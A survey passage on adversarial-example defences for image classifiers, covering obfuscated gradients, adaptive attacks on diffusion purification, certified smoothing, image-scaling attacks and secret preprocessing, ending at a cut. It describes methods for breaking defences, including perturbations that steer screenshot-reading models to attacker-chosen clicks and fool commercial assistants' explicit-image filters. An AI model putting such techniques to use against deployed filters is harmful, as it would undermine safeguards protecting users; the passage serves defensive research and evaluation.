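Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The nine came from the accepted papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. The table gives each defence's accuracy under attack. Budgets are the largest change allowed to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, except in the two rows marked "average", which use a root-mean-square change.

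| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, total variation, quilting and similar maps | ImageNet | 0.005 average | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding, a relative of rounding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Random removal of signals inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Detection from the local geometry of the data | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5 |
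| Generative purifier | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9 |
| Generative purifier | MNIST | 0.005 average | 55 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47 |
| A variant of adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15 |

The first seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six as completely circumvented and the MNIST purifier as partially circumvented. Later summaries sometimes differ. For example, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) write in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that the attacks circumvented all seven. Some of the seven proposals also included adversarial training, but the table gives their results without it.

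The first row covers Guo and colleagues' transformations. On ImageNet, the attacker reduced accuracy to zero even though the attack had to make the system choose a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake. The average change of 0.005 is little more than one level on the 0 to 255 scale. The two papers measure perturbations differently, but for an image with a typical pixel value of 0.5, the 8% changes in the original tests come to about 0.04. An attacker who took the transformations into account therefore lowered accuracy further with a perturbation roughly an eighth as large.

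The paper also lists signs that an evaluation has failed because of obfuscated gradients:

- an attack with one step does better than an attack with many
- an attack without gradients does better than one with full access to the model
- random sampling finds damaging inputs that a gradient-based search misses
- a larger perturbation budget does not increase the attacker's success
- some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit

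Feng and colleagues' retrained MNIST classifier showed the second sign when it resisted BPDA but failed badly against Square Attack, so using BPDA doesn't guarantee a thorough test. A defence can also pass all five checks and still be weak, because the checks don't cover every way an attack's search can fail.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later re-evaluated thirteen defences published after many of these methods were known. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, similar adaptive strategies broke all thirteen. One was ME-Net, the low-rank map that discards random pixels and fills the gaps. Like total-variation minimisation, it combines randomness with a reconstruction step that is hard to differentiate, and its designers had tested it against attacks built for it. But designers of defences tended to stop after an adaptive attack failed, when a better one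 would have succeeded.

Some of this work can be automated. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, describe a 2021 tool by Yao and colleagues that helps to construct adaptive attacks. Attacks on simple image transformations rarely need new techniques, since the same few (using the identity as a stand-in for the transformation, and averaging if the transformation is random) work for most of them. An unusual defence may still need a person to work out why the standard search fails.

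### Tests of simple transformations in 2025 and 2026

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests the standard image transformations against an attack meant to waste computing power. In the system attacked, a small model on a local device classifies an image itself if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker perturbs images to lower the small model's confidence, so that more of them go to the cloud, which overloads the service and delays other users. The system sent 46.3% of 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-100 images to the cloud, and a white-box attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 raised this to 99.9%.

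They then tested twelve settings of familiar image transformations in front of the small model: JPEG at three qualities, rounding to 7, 6 or 5 bits, three levels of random noise, a 3-by-3 median filter, random resizing and padding, and rounding combined with the median filter. Against an attacker who ignored the transformation, the best setting, JPEG at quality 50, lowered the share of images sent to the cloud only to 85.6%. Against an adaptive attacker, at least 99.8% of images went to the cloud with every setting. The adaptive attack used the identity in place of JPEG, rounding and the median filter, and averaged over eight draws per step for the random transformations.

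The maps also made the system slightly worse for honest users. Depending on the setting, they lowered the small model's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 points and sent up to 7.5 points more clean images to the cloud, because the model is less confident about blurred or compressed pictures, which are harder to recognise. Maps that discard detail may therefore be an unusually poor defence against an attacker with this goal, but the jump to 99.8% or more under adaptive attack fits the results for ordinary misclassification.

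*DRIFT* compares several defences on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The figures below are for one network, ResNet-v2, and a JPEG quality of 50. The unaware attack follows the gradients of the undefended classifier, and AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Unaware gradient attack (%) | Adaptive gradient attack (%) | Adaptive AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
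| JPEG | 44.97 | 41.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Random blurs, noise and colour shifts | 50.79 | 23.28 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 64.37 | | 16.32 | 3.12 |
| Input filter and adversarial training | 61.67 | | 25.12 | 24.63 |
| Four learned filters | 84.66 | 76.19 | 53.78 | 50.12 |

With JPEG compression, accuracy hardly dropped under the attack that ignored the transformation. The attack that took it into account reduced accuracy to 0%, both on this network and on the three others in the comparison. With the random transformations, accuracy was between 0% and about 11%.

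The last row is the paper's proposal, a random ensemble of four small filters in front of an unchanged classifier. Attacks that average over random transformations work because the gradients through different transformations tend to point in similar directions, so one perturbation can defeat many of them. The defence therefore trains its filters to have dissimilar gradients. Similarity between two filters is measured by the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

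An experiment with different training goals shows that an attack that does not account for the filters can reveal little about their robustness. Filters trained without the disagreement terms scored 75.66% against such an attack, and the full version scored 76.19%. Under the adaptive attack, they scored 3.70% and the full version scored 53.78%.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 53.78% figure. The paper's theorem covers a perturbation made for one filter and then tried on the others, but an attacker can optimise against all four at once. The adaptive attack that combined averaging with BPDA was also weaker than it should have been. It left the system with 60.19% accuracy, more than averaging alone did, probably because the filters are already differentiable and BPDA's identity approximation is less accurate than their true derivatives.

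The designers compared the computed gradients with the actual change in error after a tiny step and found close agreement. This rules out missing or plainly wrong gradients, but it doesn't show that following the gradients leads to the most damaging input within the budget.

### The case for cheap maps

Defenders can fairly reply that many real attackers will not know about the map. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked models that take a screenshot and an instruction and return the coordinates to click. Small changes to the screenshot, within a budget of 16/255, made the models click outside the right area or inside one the attacker chose. Ran and Zhao then compressed or lightly blurred the attacked screenshots without adapting the attack to these changes.

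| Model and map | Accuracy on clean screenshots (%) | Attack causes any wrong click (%) | Attack causes the chosen click (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, no map | 84.20 | 75.07 | 44.86 |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG at quality 75 | 79.25 | 19.61 | 4.55 |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82 | 20.92 | 3.12 |
| UGround, no map | 88.29 | 72.93 | 62.67 |
| UGround, JPEG at quality 75 | 87.50 | 16.83 | 3.75 |
| UGround, blur | 87.66 | 13.09 | 2.25 |

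The reduction is large, and the map itself probably causes some of the remaining wrong clicks. Ran and Zhao state that the results do not establish robustness against an attack optimised through the map.

Even against attackers who don't know about the transformation, its benefit has to outweigh the loss of accuracy on clean screenshots. For OS-Atlas, JPEG compression lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points and raises accuracy on attacked screenshots from roughly 21% to 68%, if we ignore tasks that the model gets right only after compression. It therefore reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than about 10% of screenshots carry such an attack. For UGround, the threshold is about 2%, because compression lowers clean accuracy by less than a point. A developer might accept a transformation even when attacks are rarer than this, since a click that an attacker has chosen can do more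 harm than an ordinary mistake.

Image transformations hinder an unaware attacker more in some attacks than in others. An attack that chooses where a model clicks must get several digits right, and compression easily disrupts that. Making a model unsure requires much less precision, which may be why JPEG compression helped so little in Gu and colleagues' tests. Some attacks survive ordinary image processing without being designed to. Zhang and colleagues perturbed images using public models and submitted them to commercial AI assistants, whose internal workings they did not know. Their attacks on identity recognition and on filters for explicit images succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The perturbed images still worked after common kinds of degradation, and a screenshot of one misled a reverse image search.

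Keeping the map secret also gives little protection against an attacker who can query the finished system, because every image they submit goes through the map and the answers reflect its effect. In Gu and colleagues' undefended system, an attacker who could see only whether an image went to the cloud tried up to 30 random perturbations per image and raised the share of images sent there from 46.3% to 88.5%. Fu and colleagues describe an attack that adapts to a defence without access to the model. The defence distorts the scores that a classifier reports to mislead an attacker who tries to lower them. The attack switches between lowering and raising the scores whenever progress stalls, which reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

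An image transformation can also supplement adversarial training instead of replacing it. In the ImageNet comparison, adding a fixed smoothing filter to adversarial training raised accuracy under adaptive AutoAttack from 3.12% to 24.63% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3 points. But 3.12% is very low for adversarial training, so a better trained classifier may gain much less, just as Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier gained much less from rounding.

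## Restoring inputs with generative models

A generative model trained on clean images learns what such images tend to look like, so it can be more selective about what it changes than JPEG compression, which treats every image alike. The defender uses the model to replace an input with a nearby image that is more likely under the model, then classifies the replacement. Researchers call this adversarial purification.

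A normaliser gives a clean image and its attacked version the same normal form, whereas a purifier only moves both towards likely images. Nothing ensures that the two images become identical, so the classifier may still label them differently.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend was one of two purifiers among the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues re-examined in 2018. It uses a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. It works through the image in order and changes each pixel to the most likely value within a fixed distance of its original value. A BPDA attack reduced accuracy with this defence to 9% on CIFAR-10.

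Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into an image. For each input, the defender searches for the list that produces the image closest to the input, then classifies that image instead. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under attack, but Athalye and colleagues found misclassified images among the generator's outputs, close to digits that the classifier got right. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so attacks with these images failed only because Defense-GAN's search is imprecise.

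A better generator does not solve the problem. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, tried a similar search with StyleGAN2, which produces realistic faces. With this purification, an eyeglasses classifier was 97.76% accurate on clean photographs but 10.80% accurate under a BPDA attack with a budget of 16/255.

### Adding noise and removing it again

The same paper proposed DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images. DiffPure has three steps:

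1. Choose a noise level t between 0 and 1, and mix the input x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1: x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows.
2. Run the denoiser back from level t to level 0 in dozens of small steps. Each step removes some noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues usually set t to 0.1. With the standard noise schedule, this adds noise to each pixel value with a standard deviation about five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. Large shapes remain visible, and the denoiser redraws the fine detail.

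Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the content that the classifier needs. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as the noise increases. They also prove that, with high probability, the distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most

‖e‖ + C₁ · √(exp(2γ) − 1) + C₂ · γ

where e is the perturbation, γ grows with the noise level, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on it. The last two terms are the cost of adding noise and rebuilding the image. The bound is never smaller than ‖e‖, so it does not prove that purification brings the image any closer to the clean original.

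*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The best level was around 200 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise steps, or t = 0.2. Adjusting the noise to each input may not help. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* found that, on images of web-shop pages, robustness came from the overall noise level and estimating a level for each input added nothing.

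Purification does not usually recover the original image. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification increased the distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64, mainly because the purifier redraws detail at random. When they held the random noise fixed, inputs that started about 1.00 from their centre ended up about 0.24 from it. A normaliser would reduce that distance to zero, but the purifier only shrinks it, so an attacker may still find a boundary between labels inside the smaller region.

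The noise does not completely hide the attack. At t = 0.1, if a clean image and its attacked version are a distance of 1.08 apart, the distributions of their noisy copies have centres about six standard deviations apart. Someone with both noise-free images could tell which one a noisy copy came from more than 99.9% of the time. The noise obscures the change to any one pixel, but not the pattern across all 3,072 values, so information about the attack still reaches the denoiser.

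### How the measured robustness fell

In its first tests, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. This was 5.44 percentage points more than the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it kept 40.93%.

Later tests gave much lower figures. Lee and Kim changed how the attack computed its gradients. *ADBM* (2024) retested the defence with a stronger attack before proposing an improved purifier. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient code in *DiffBreak*. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) combined exact gradients with repeated purification of each attacked image in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Liu and Wei held the noise fixed. The table shows accuracy under attack for DiffPure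 or close variants.

| Test | Dataset and budget | Earlier gradient and accuracy (%) | New gradient and accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adjoint, 74.38 | Surrogate, 46.84 |
| *ADBM* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Surrogate, 51.13 | Exact, 45.83 |
| Kassis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Exact with errors, 62.11 | Exact, 48.05 |
| Liu and Wei | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Exact, noise varies, 71.9 | Exact, noise fixed, 23.7 |
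| Liu and Wei | ImageNet, 4/255 | BPDA, noise varies, 63.7 | BPDA, noise fixed, 29.5 |
| Du and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adjoint, 70.64 | Exact, 42.75 |
| Du and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | Adjoint, 40.93 | Exact, 22.00 |

The classifiers and test images differ between rows, and sometimes within them, but the four CIFAR-10 tests that let the noise vary all gave accuracies under attack between 42% and 49%. In Lee and Kim's comparison, an adversarially trained classifier of the same design as theirs scored 66.01%. DiffPure therefore no longer leads on CIFAR-10, although its clean accuracy is still slightly higher.

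### Why memory misled the early tests

To compute an exact gradient, software normally stores the intermediate results of a calculation and then works backwards through them. DiffPure runs a large network dozens of times for each image, so the memory needed grows with every step. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. Researchers have used four ways around this:

- BPDA usually treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this is roughly true of JPEG and blurring, but not of diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images substantially.
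- The adjoint method solves a second equation backwards from the purified image to the input, so it does not need to store the steps. It is exact in theory, but errors in the numerical solution can spoil the gradient.
- The surrogate method replaces many denoising steps with a few larger ones that remove the same amount of noise, then computes the exact gradient of this shorter process.
- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step and repeats the rest of the calculation on the way back. The gradient is exact and the extra memory small, but the attack takes about twice as long.

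Du and colleagues measured 86.08% accuracy for DiffPure under attacks using BPDA, compared with 42.75% under attacks using the exact gradient on the same CIFAR-10 images. An earlier type of purifier, which repeatedly nudges the image towards likely ones without first adding a large amount of noise, had 49.80% accuracy under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients.

Kassis and colleagues also found an error in how checkpointing was implemented, where rounding in a widely used library could make the denoiser run at slightly different noise levels on the forward and backward passes. A more serious error affected MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide it. The original evaluation ignored the guidance when computing gradients, although the input affects the output only through it. When the gradients included the guidance, accuracy on CIFAR-10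 fell from 92.67% to 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

The computation required also keeps test samples small. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a full-gradient attack on a diffusion purifier processed about 16 images a day on each A100 graphics processor. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images per dataset, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points. Small differences between the results in the table could therefore be due to chance.

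### Why randomness misled them

Each run of the purifier draws new noise, which Liu and Wei estimate causes about 170 times as much variation in the output as small changes to the input do. As a result, an attack computed for one draw of noise correlates only weakly (0.08) with the best attack on another. Averaging gradients over several draws raised the correlation to 0.17.

When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) later concluded that these defences rely on randomness to evade attacks and do little to remove the perturbation.

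Liu and Wei's figure of 23.7% is for an attacker who knows the noise in advance. A real attacker normally wouldn't, because the defender draws the noise after receiving the image. In that respect, fresh noise resembles a cryptographic key. Comparing this figure with the original 71.9% shows that shrinking the differences between inputs accounts for some of the robustness, but most of it came from the difficulty of attacking a defence whose noise keeps changing.

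As with random image transformations, an attacker may be able to resubmit an image until one run fails. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that tests with a single purification understate this risk. A majority vote reduces the risk. If an attack succeeds in 20% of runs, a vote over ten purified copies is wrong less than 1% of the time.

Kassis and colleagues measured both cases on CIFAR-10, using exact gradients and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 17.19% when one failure in ten counted as a success for the attacker, and 39.45% with a majority vote. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and eight purified copies, one classifier scored 12.11% and 29.69% respectively. The lower figures apply to a service that lets people retry, such as an upload filter. Retrying helps much less if the service takes a vote for every submission.

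An attack can also look too strong if it tries many versions of an image and stops at the first one the classifier gets wrong, because that error may come only from an unlucky draw of the purifier's noise. Du and colleagues tested this by rerunning *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, and purifying each resulting image 50 times. DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% that *DiffAttack* had reported.

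### Replies from defenders

Researchers who still favour purification have mostly accepted the stronger tests and tried to build better purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for example, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models and uses full gradients in its evaluation.

Lee and Kim proposed purifying each image eight times, with less noise in the early rounds, and combining ten such runs. This raised accuracy under attack from 46.84% to 55.82% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it reached 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained classifier they compared. The attacks used surrogate gradients, so an attack with exact gradients might lower these accuracies. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* instead trains the diffusion model on perturbed images, which loses some of the convenience of a ready-made model.

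Simply putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier may reduce its robustness. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped, but Lee and Kim used stronger attacks and found that adding DiffPure lowered one such classifier's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

The best argument for purification is that the defender does not have to choose in advance which type of attack to defend against. In Nie and colleagues' tests, when the attacker shifted pixels to slightly different positions, a classifier trained against limited changes to each pixel's value kept only 4.8% accuracy, while DiffPure kept 55.0%, but DiffPure's figure predates the improved evaluations.

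Kassis and colleagues exploited it with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, which noise does not easily mask. Instead of the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, they limited how different the images could look, according to a standard measure of perceptual similarity. Accuracy under this attack fell to 2.73% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting. These results are not comparable with those for a per-pixel limit of 8/255, because the attacker could change individual pixels by more.

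*TARO* (2026) confirms that DiffPure-style purifiers score 0.0% under the smooth attack on CIFAR-10 and reports that its own purifier is substantially more robust. Its test averaged gradients over 20 noise draws per step, while Kassis and colleagues used 128, so a more thorough attack might succeed more often.

### A version with a guarantee

A denoiser and a classifier can provide a mathematical guarantee of robustness when combined with randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that Awasthi and colleagues also used. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) runs each noisy copy through a denoiser D before passing it to the classifier F.

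The certified radius is the usual one for randomised smoothing,

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ is the normal distribution function, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two labels for one noisy copy. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64.

The proof does not depend on what the denoiser does. Consider all the noisy images to which F(D(·)) gives label A. A noisy copy of x falls in this set with probability p_A. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r. However the set is shaped, its probability can fall no lower than

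Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The top class's minimum probability stays above this limit as long as r is less than R. The guarantee therefore comes from the overlap between the two clouds and from the vote, so it would hold for any denoiser, even one that an attacker knows perfectly.

The denoiser is there to help the classifier recognise noisy images correctly, which raises p_A for the right label. Salman and colleagues say their denoisers are meant to remove the added Gaussian noise, not the attacker's perturbation.

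Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. In experiments on ImageNet, an ordinary classifier with no denoiser had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5, and adding a denoiser raised this to 33%. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52% without a denoiser.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser and reached 71.1% at the same radius, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Some of the gain may come from a stronger classifier and the extra data used to train it. They ran the denoiser only once per copy because classifiers were less accurate after the full sequence of steps. They suspect that the extra steps destroy information about the original image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised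 Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved on these results by training on the cases where the denoiser's output is hardest for the classifier.

A radius of 0.5 is small for an ImageNet picture. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values, changes each by only about a third of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. A budget of 4/255 per colour value allows perturbations up to about 6.1 long. At a radius of 3, Carlini and colleagues certified only 13.1% of images, fewer than some earlier methods.

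Adding a vote over noisy copies to DiffPure would not certify it against the usual attacks, because DiffPure adds too little noise. Its noise on CIFAR-10 at t = 0.1 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the certified radius would be only about 0.65 at 99.9% confidence, while a change of 8/255 to every colour value has an L2 length of 1.74. More noise would extend the radius but also remove more of the image. Certification is also slow. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report, 100,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 image take about two minutes on an A100. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies.

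## When the pre-processing step creates the weakness

Most image classifiers have a pre-processing step even when nobody has added one as a defence. They accept pictures of one fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so software first shrinks each photograph to fit. An attacker who knows which pixels the software uses can change only those. Someone looking at the full-size picture may then see something quite different from what the classifier receives.

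*Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced these image-scaling attacks and showed that they could work even against online services that didn't disclose how they scaled images. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues worked out why the attacks succeed and tested remedies.

### A scaler that skips pixels

Take a row of eight light grey pixels, each with a value of 200 on the 0 to 255 scale, and shrink it to two pixels. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel out of every four, say the first and the fifth. Suppose the attacker sets those two to 0:

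0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200

The reduced row is 0, 0. Three quarters of the original is still light grey, but the classifier receives only black. In two dimensions, the attacker needs to change an even smaller share of the pixels. When an image of 896 by 896 pixels shrinks to 224 by 224, the scaler reads one pixel in 16. An attacker who sets those pixels can make a picture of a cat shrink into a picture of a dog.

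Other methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. Let σ be the kernel width, which is the number of old pixels in one direction that the average covers, and let β be the scaling ratio, the old width divided by the new one. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share of pixels that the scaler reads is at most

(σ/β)²

The scaler can cover the whole image only if σ ≥ β. Even then, the weights should be equal, because a pixel with a weight close to zero barely affects the scaled image.

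Quiring and colleagues checked three widely used image libraries. In OpenCV and TensorFlow, bilinear scaling used a kernel width of 2 whatever the ratio, so it read at most 25% of the pixels at a ratio of 4 and 4% at a ratio of 10. An attacker could lower the share further by submitting a larger image. Pillow widened the kernel along with the ratio for every method except nearest-neighbour scaling. All three libraries offered area scaling, which uses a kernel as wide as the ratio and gives every pixel the same weight. Area scaling would reduce the altered row above to 150, 150, a slightly darker grey.

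### Restoring the pixels that the scaler reads

Developers who cannot switch to area scaling can put a filter in front of their existing scaler. Quiring and colleagues proposed one that replaces each pixel the scaler will read with the median of a surrounding window, 2β pixels wide and 2β high. The filter ignores any other pixels in the window that the scaler will read. In the example, all the remaining pixels are 200, so the filter changes both 0s back to 200. A faster version uses a random pixel from the window instead of the median.

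They tested both remedies on 600 pairs of ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if the classifier assigned the scaled image to the hidden picture's class and people looking at the full-size image noticed only the original. Most of the 36 volunteers failed to spot the attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. The volunteers always spotted the attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

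Attackers who adapted to area scaling could still get the hidden picture to the classifier, but the picture was visible in every full-size image. The filters stopped all the attacks that weren't designed to evade them. With the median filter, the classifier recovered its original prediction for at least 99.6% of attacked images and kept it for at least 98.9% of unaltered ones. With the random filter, these minimums were 88.1% and 89.1%. To get past the median filter, an adaptive attacker had to rewrite about 40% of the pixels in each window, and even rewriting 20% left obvious traces.

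In these tests, the attacker was assumed to want to replace the whole picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) considers an attacker who uses the scaler to hide an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which takes much smaller changes. Suppose a window contains the values 90, 95, 100, 103 and 110, so its median is 100. Raising the median to 200 requires changing three pixels by a total of 287 levels, while raising it to 103 requires changing one pixel by 3 levels.

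The attacker in these experiments could see only the predicted labels. The table shows how often one attack stayed within a fixed perturbation limit when the system shrank ImageNet pictures from 672 to 224 pixels across. The limit accounts for the difference in image size.

| What the attacker targets | Success after 10,000 queries (%) | Success after 20,000 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, small images | 33.0 | 53.0 |
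| Scaler and classifier | 74.0 | 90.0 |
| Median filter, scaler and classifier | 39.2 | 67.0 |

The unprotected scaler makes the classifier much easier to attack, and the median filter only partly corrects this. The random filter did better. Averaged over its random choices, it gives every pixel in the window equal weight, and Gao and colleagues found no way to exploit the scaler behind it, although the classifier's own weaknesses remain.

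Three detectors designed to find hidden pictures also missed these smaller changes. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports that newer detectors reliably catch attacks that change the entire reduced image, even when the attacker adapts to the detectors.

### Different images that shrink to the same one

Area scaling uses every pixel, but it can still turn different images into the same output. Four pixels with the value 100 have the same average as stripes of 200, 0, 200 and 0, so a classifier behind the scaler receives the same input for plain grey as for stripes. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because a scaler computes fewer weighted sums than there are input pixels, so some pattern of changes to the pixels must cancel out in every sum.

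Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, looked for such patterns in the scalers of models that answer questions about images. A pattern is usable only if it fits within the 256 levels of a pixel value. For 17 of 20 scaler configurations, they could construct pairs of images that have opposite correct answers to the same question but are identical when they reach the model. For the other three, they proved that their method could not produce a pair. A model's average accuracy on such a pair is exactly 50%, however long it reasons, unless it gets a new version of the image. People who label the full-size pictures cannot notice the problem.

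### What an attacker gains from knowing the map

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) attacked an ImageNet classifier through several common pre-processing steps, again seeing only its output labels. They allowed 5,000 queries per image and measured the length of the smallest change that produced a wrong label, so a shorter length means a stronger attack. The figures are averages for HopSkipJump, one of the attacks they tried.

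| Map | Attacker unaware of the map | Attacker who knows the map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour scaling from 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear scaling from 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Bilinear scaling makes the attack about seven times weaker when the attacker is unaware of the scaling, but most of that protection disappears once the attacker knows about it. More queries do not make up for this missing knowledge. In tests with nearest-neighbour scaling and JPEG, a similar attack stopped improving after about 10,000 queries, and the version that did not account for the pre-processing never became as effective as the version that did.

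An attacker who doesn't know about the pre-processing wastes effort on changes that it discards. With cropping, for example, some of the perturbation falls on the margins, which the classifier never receives. An attacker who knows the scaling method can avoid this waste by submitting images that are already 224 pixels across, which the scaler leaves unchanged. Once the search has found an adversarial image at this size, a formula gives the smallest change to the large photograph that makes it shrink to that image. With nearest-neighbour scaling, this change is about as small as the one needed without pre-processing, because only the pixels that the scaler reads have to change.

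Rounding and scaling need different treatment, since a rounded image can take only certain values. Here the attacker applies the map to each trial image before submitting it and concentrates on directions that change the map's output. In this test, rounding and JPEG made the classifier easier to attack, as the attacker needed a smaller change than with no map. Results were mixed when the attacker had to cause a particular wrong label.

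### Keeping the map secret

An attacker who does not know the pre-processing step can often work it out. Sitawarin and colleagues start with two almost identical images that get different labels. They guess the step and alter both images in ways that would make no difference if the guess were right. If the labels change, the guess was wrong. On publicly hosted classifiers, the method took an average of 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 for a JPEG quality setting and 49 for a common type of scaling. Identifying an arbitrary scaling size took 632 queries. The attacker needs to do this only once per system.

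Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested secrecy as a defence on Magika, Google's neural network for identifying file types. Gmail used Magika to help send attachments to the right specialised virus scanner. Magika read only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken in equal parts from the beginning, middle and end, so an attacker could ignore nearly all of a large file. Google had also published the network, so an attacker could calculate which bytes to change, and changing a few was usually enough.

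Nasr and colleagues then considered a defender who keeps the deployed network private and reads the three segments from secret positions. The attacker trains substitute networks on segments shifted at random by up to a few hundred bytes, looks for changes that fool the substitutes, and tries those changes on the real system. With one substitute, the secret positions greatly reduced the attacker's success. But when the researchers trained up to 4,096 substitutes, changes designed to fool all of them at once succeeded more than 90% of the time.

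Keeping the position secret fails because the number of plausible positions is limited, and changes that work for thousands of them will probably work for the real one too. The attacker can also send test files to narrow down the positions, which reduces the number of substitutes needed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that hidden offsets make an attack require more computation but cannot stop someone with enough computing power. The defence does, however, lose little or no accuracy on ordinary files.

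They had more success with a secret key. Their map scrambles each block of 16 bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, and the network learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker cannot cover all the possible keys with substitutes, because there are far too many. Even with 512 substitutes, an attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Full AES would also hide the file type from the network, and adding rounds reduced accuracy.

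Google deployed this version. It protects against attacks developed on substitute models, but an attacker who obtains the key and the network, or who can query the real system many times, may still succeed. Replacing a leaked key requires retraining the network.

### Judging one version and using another

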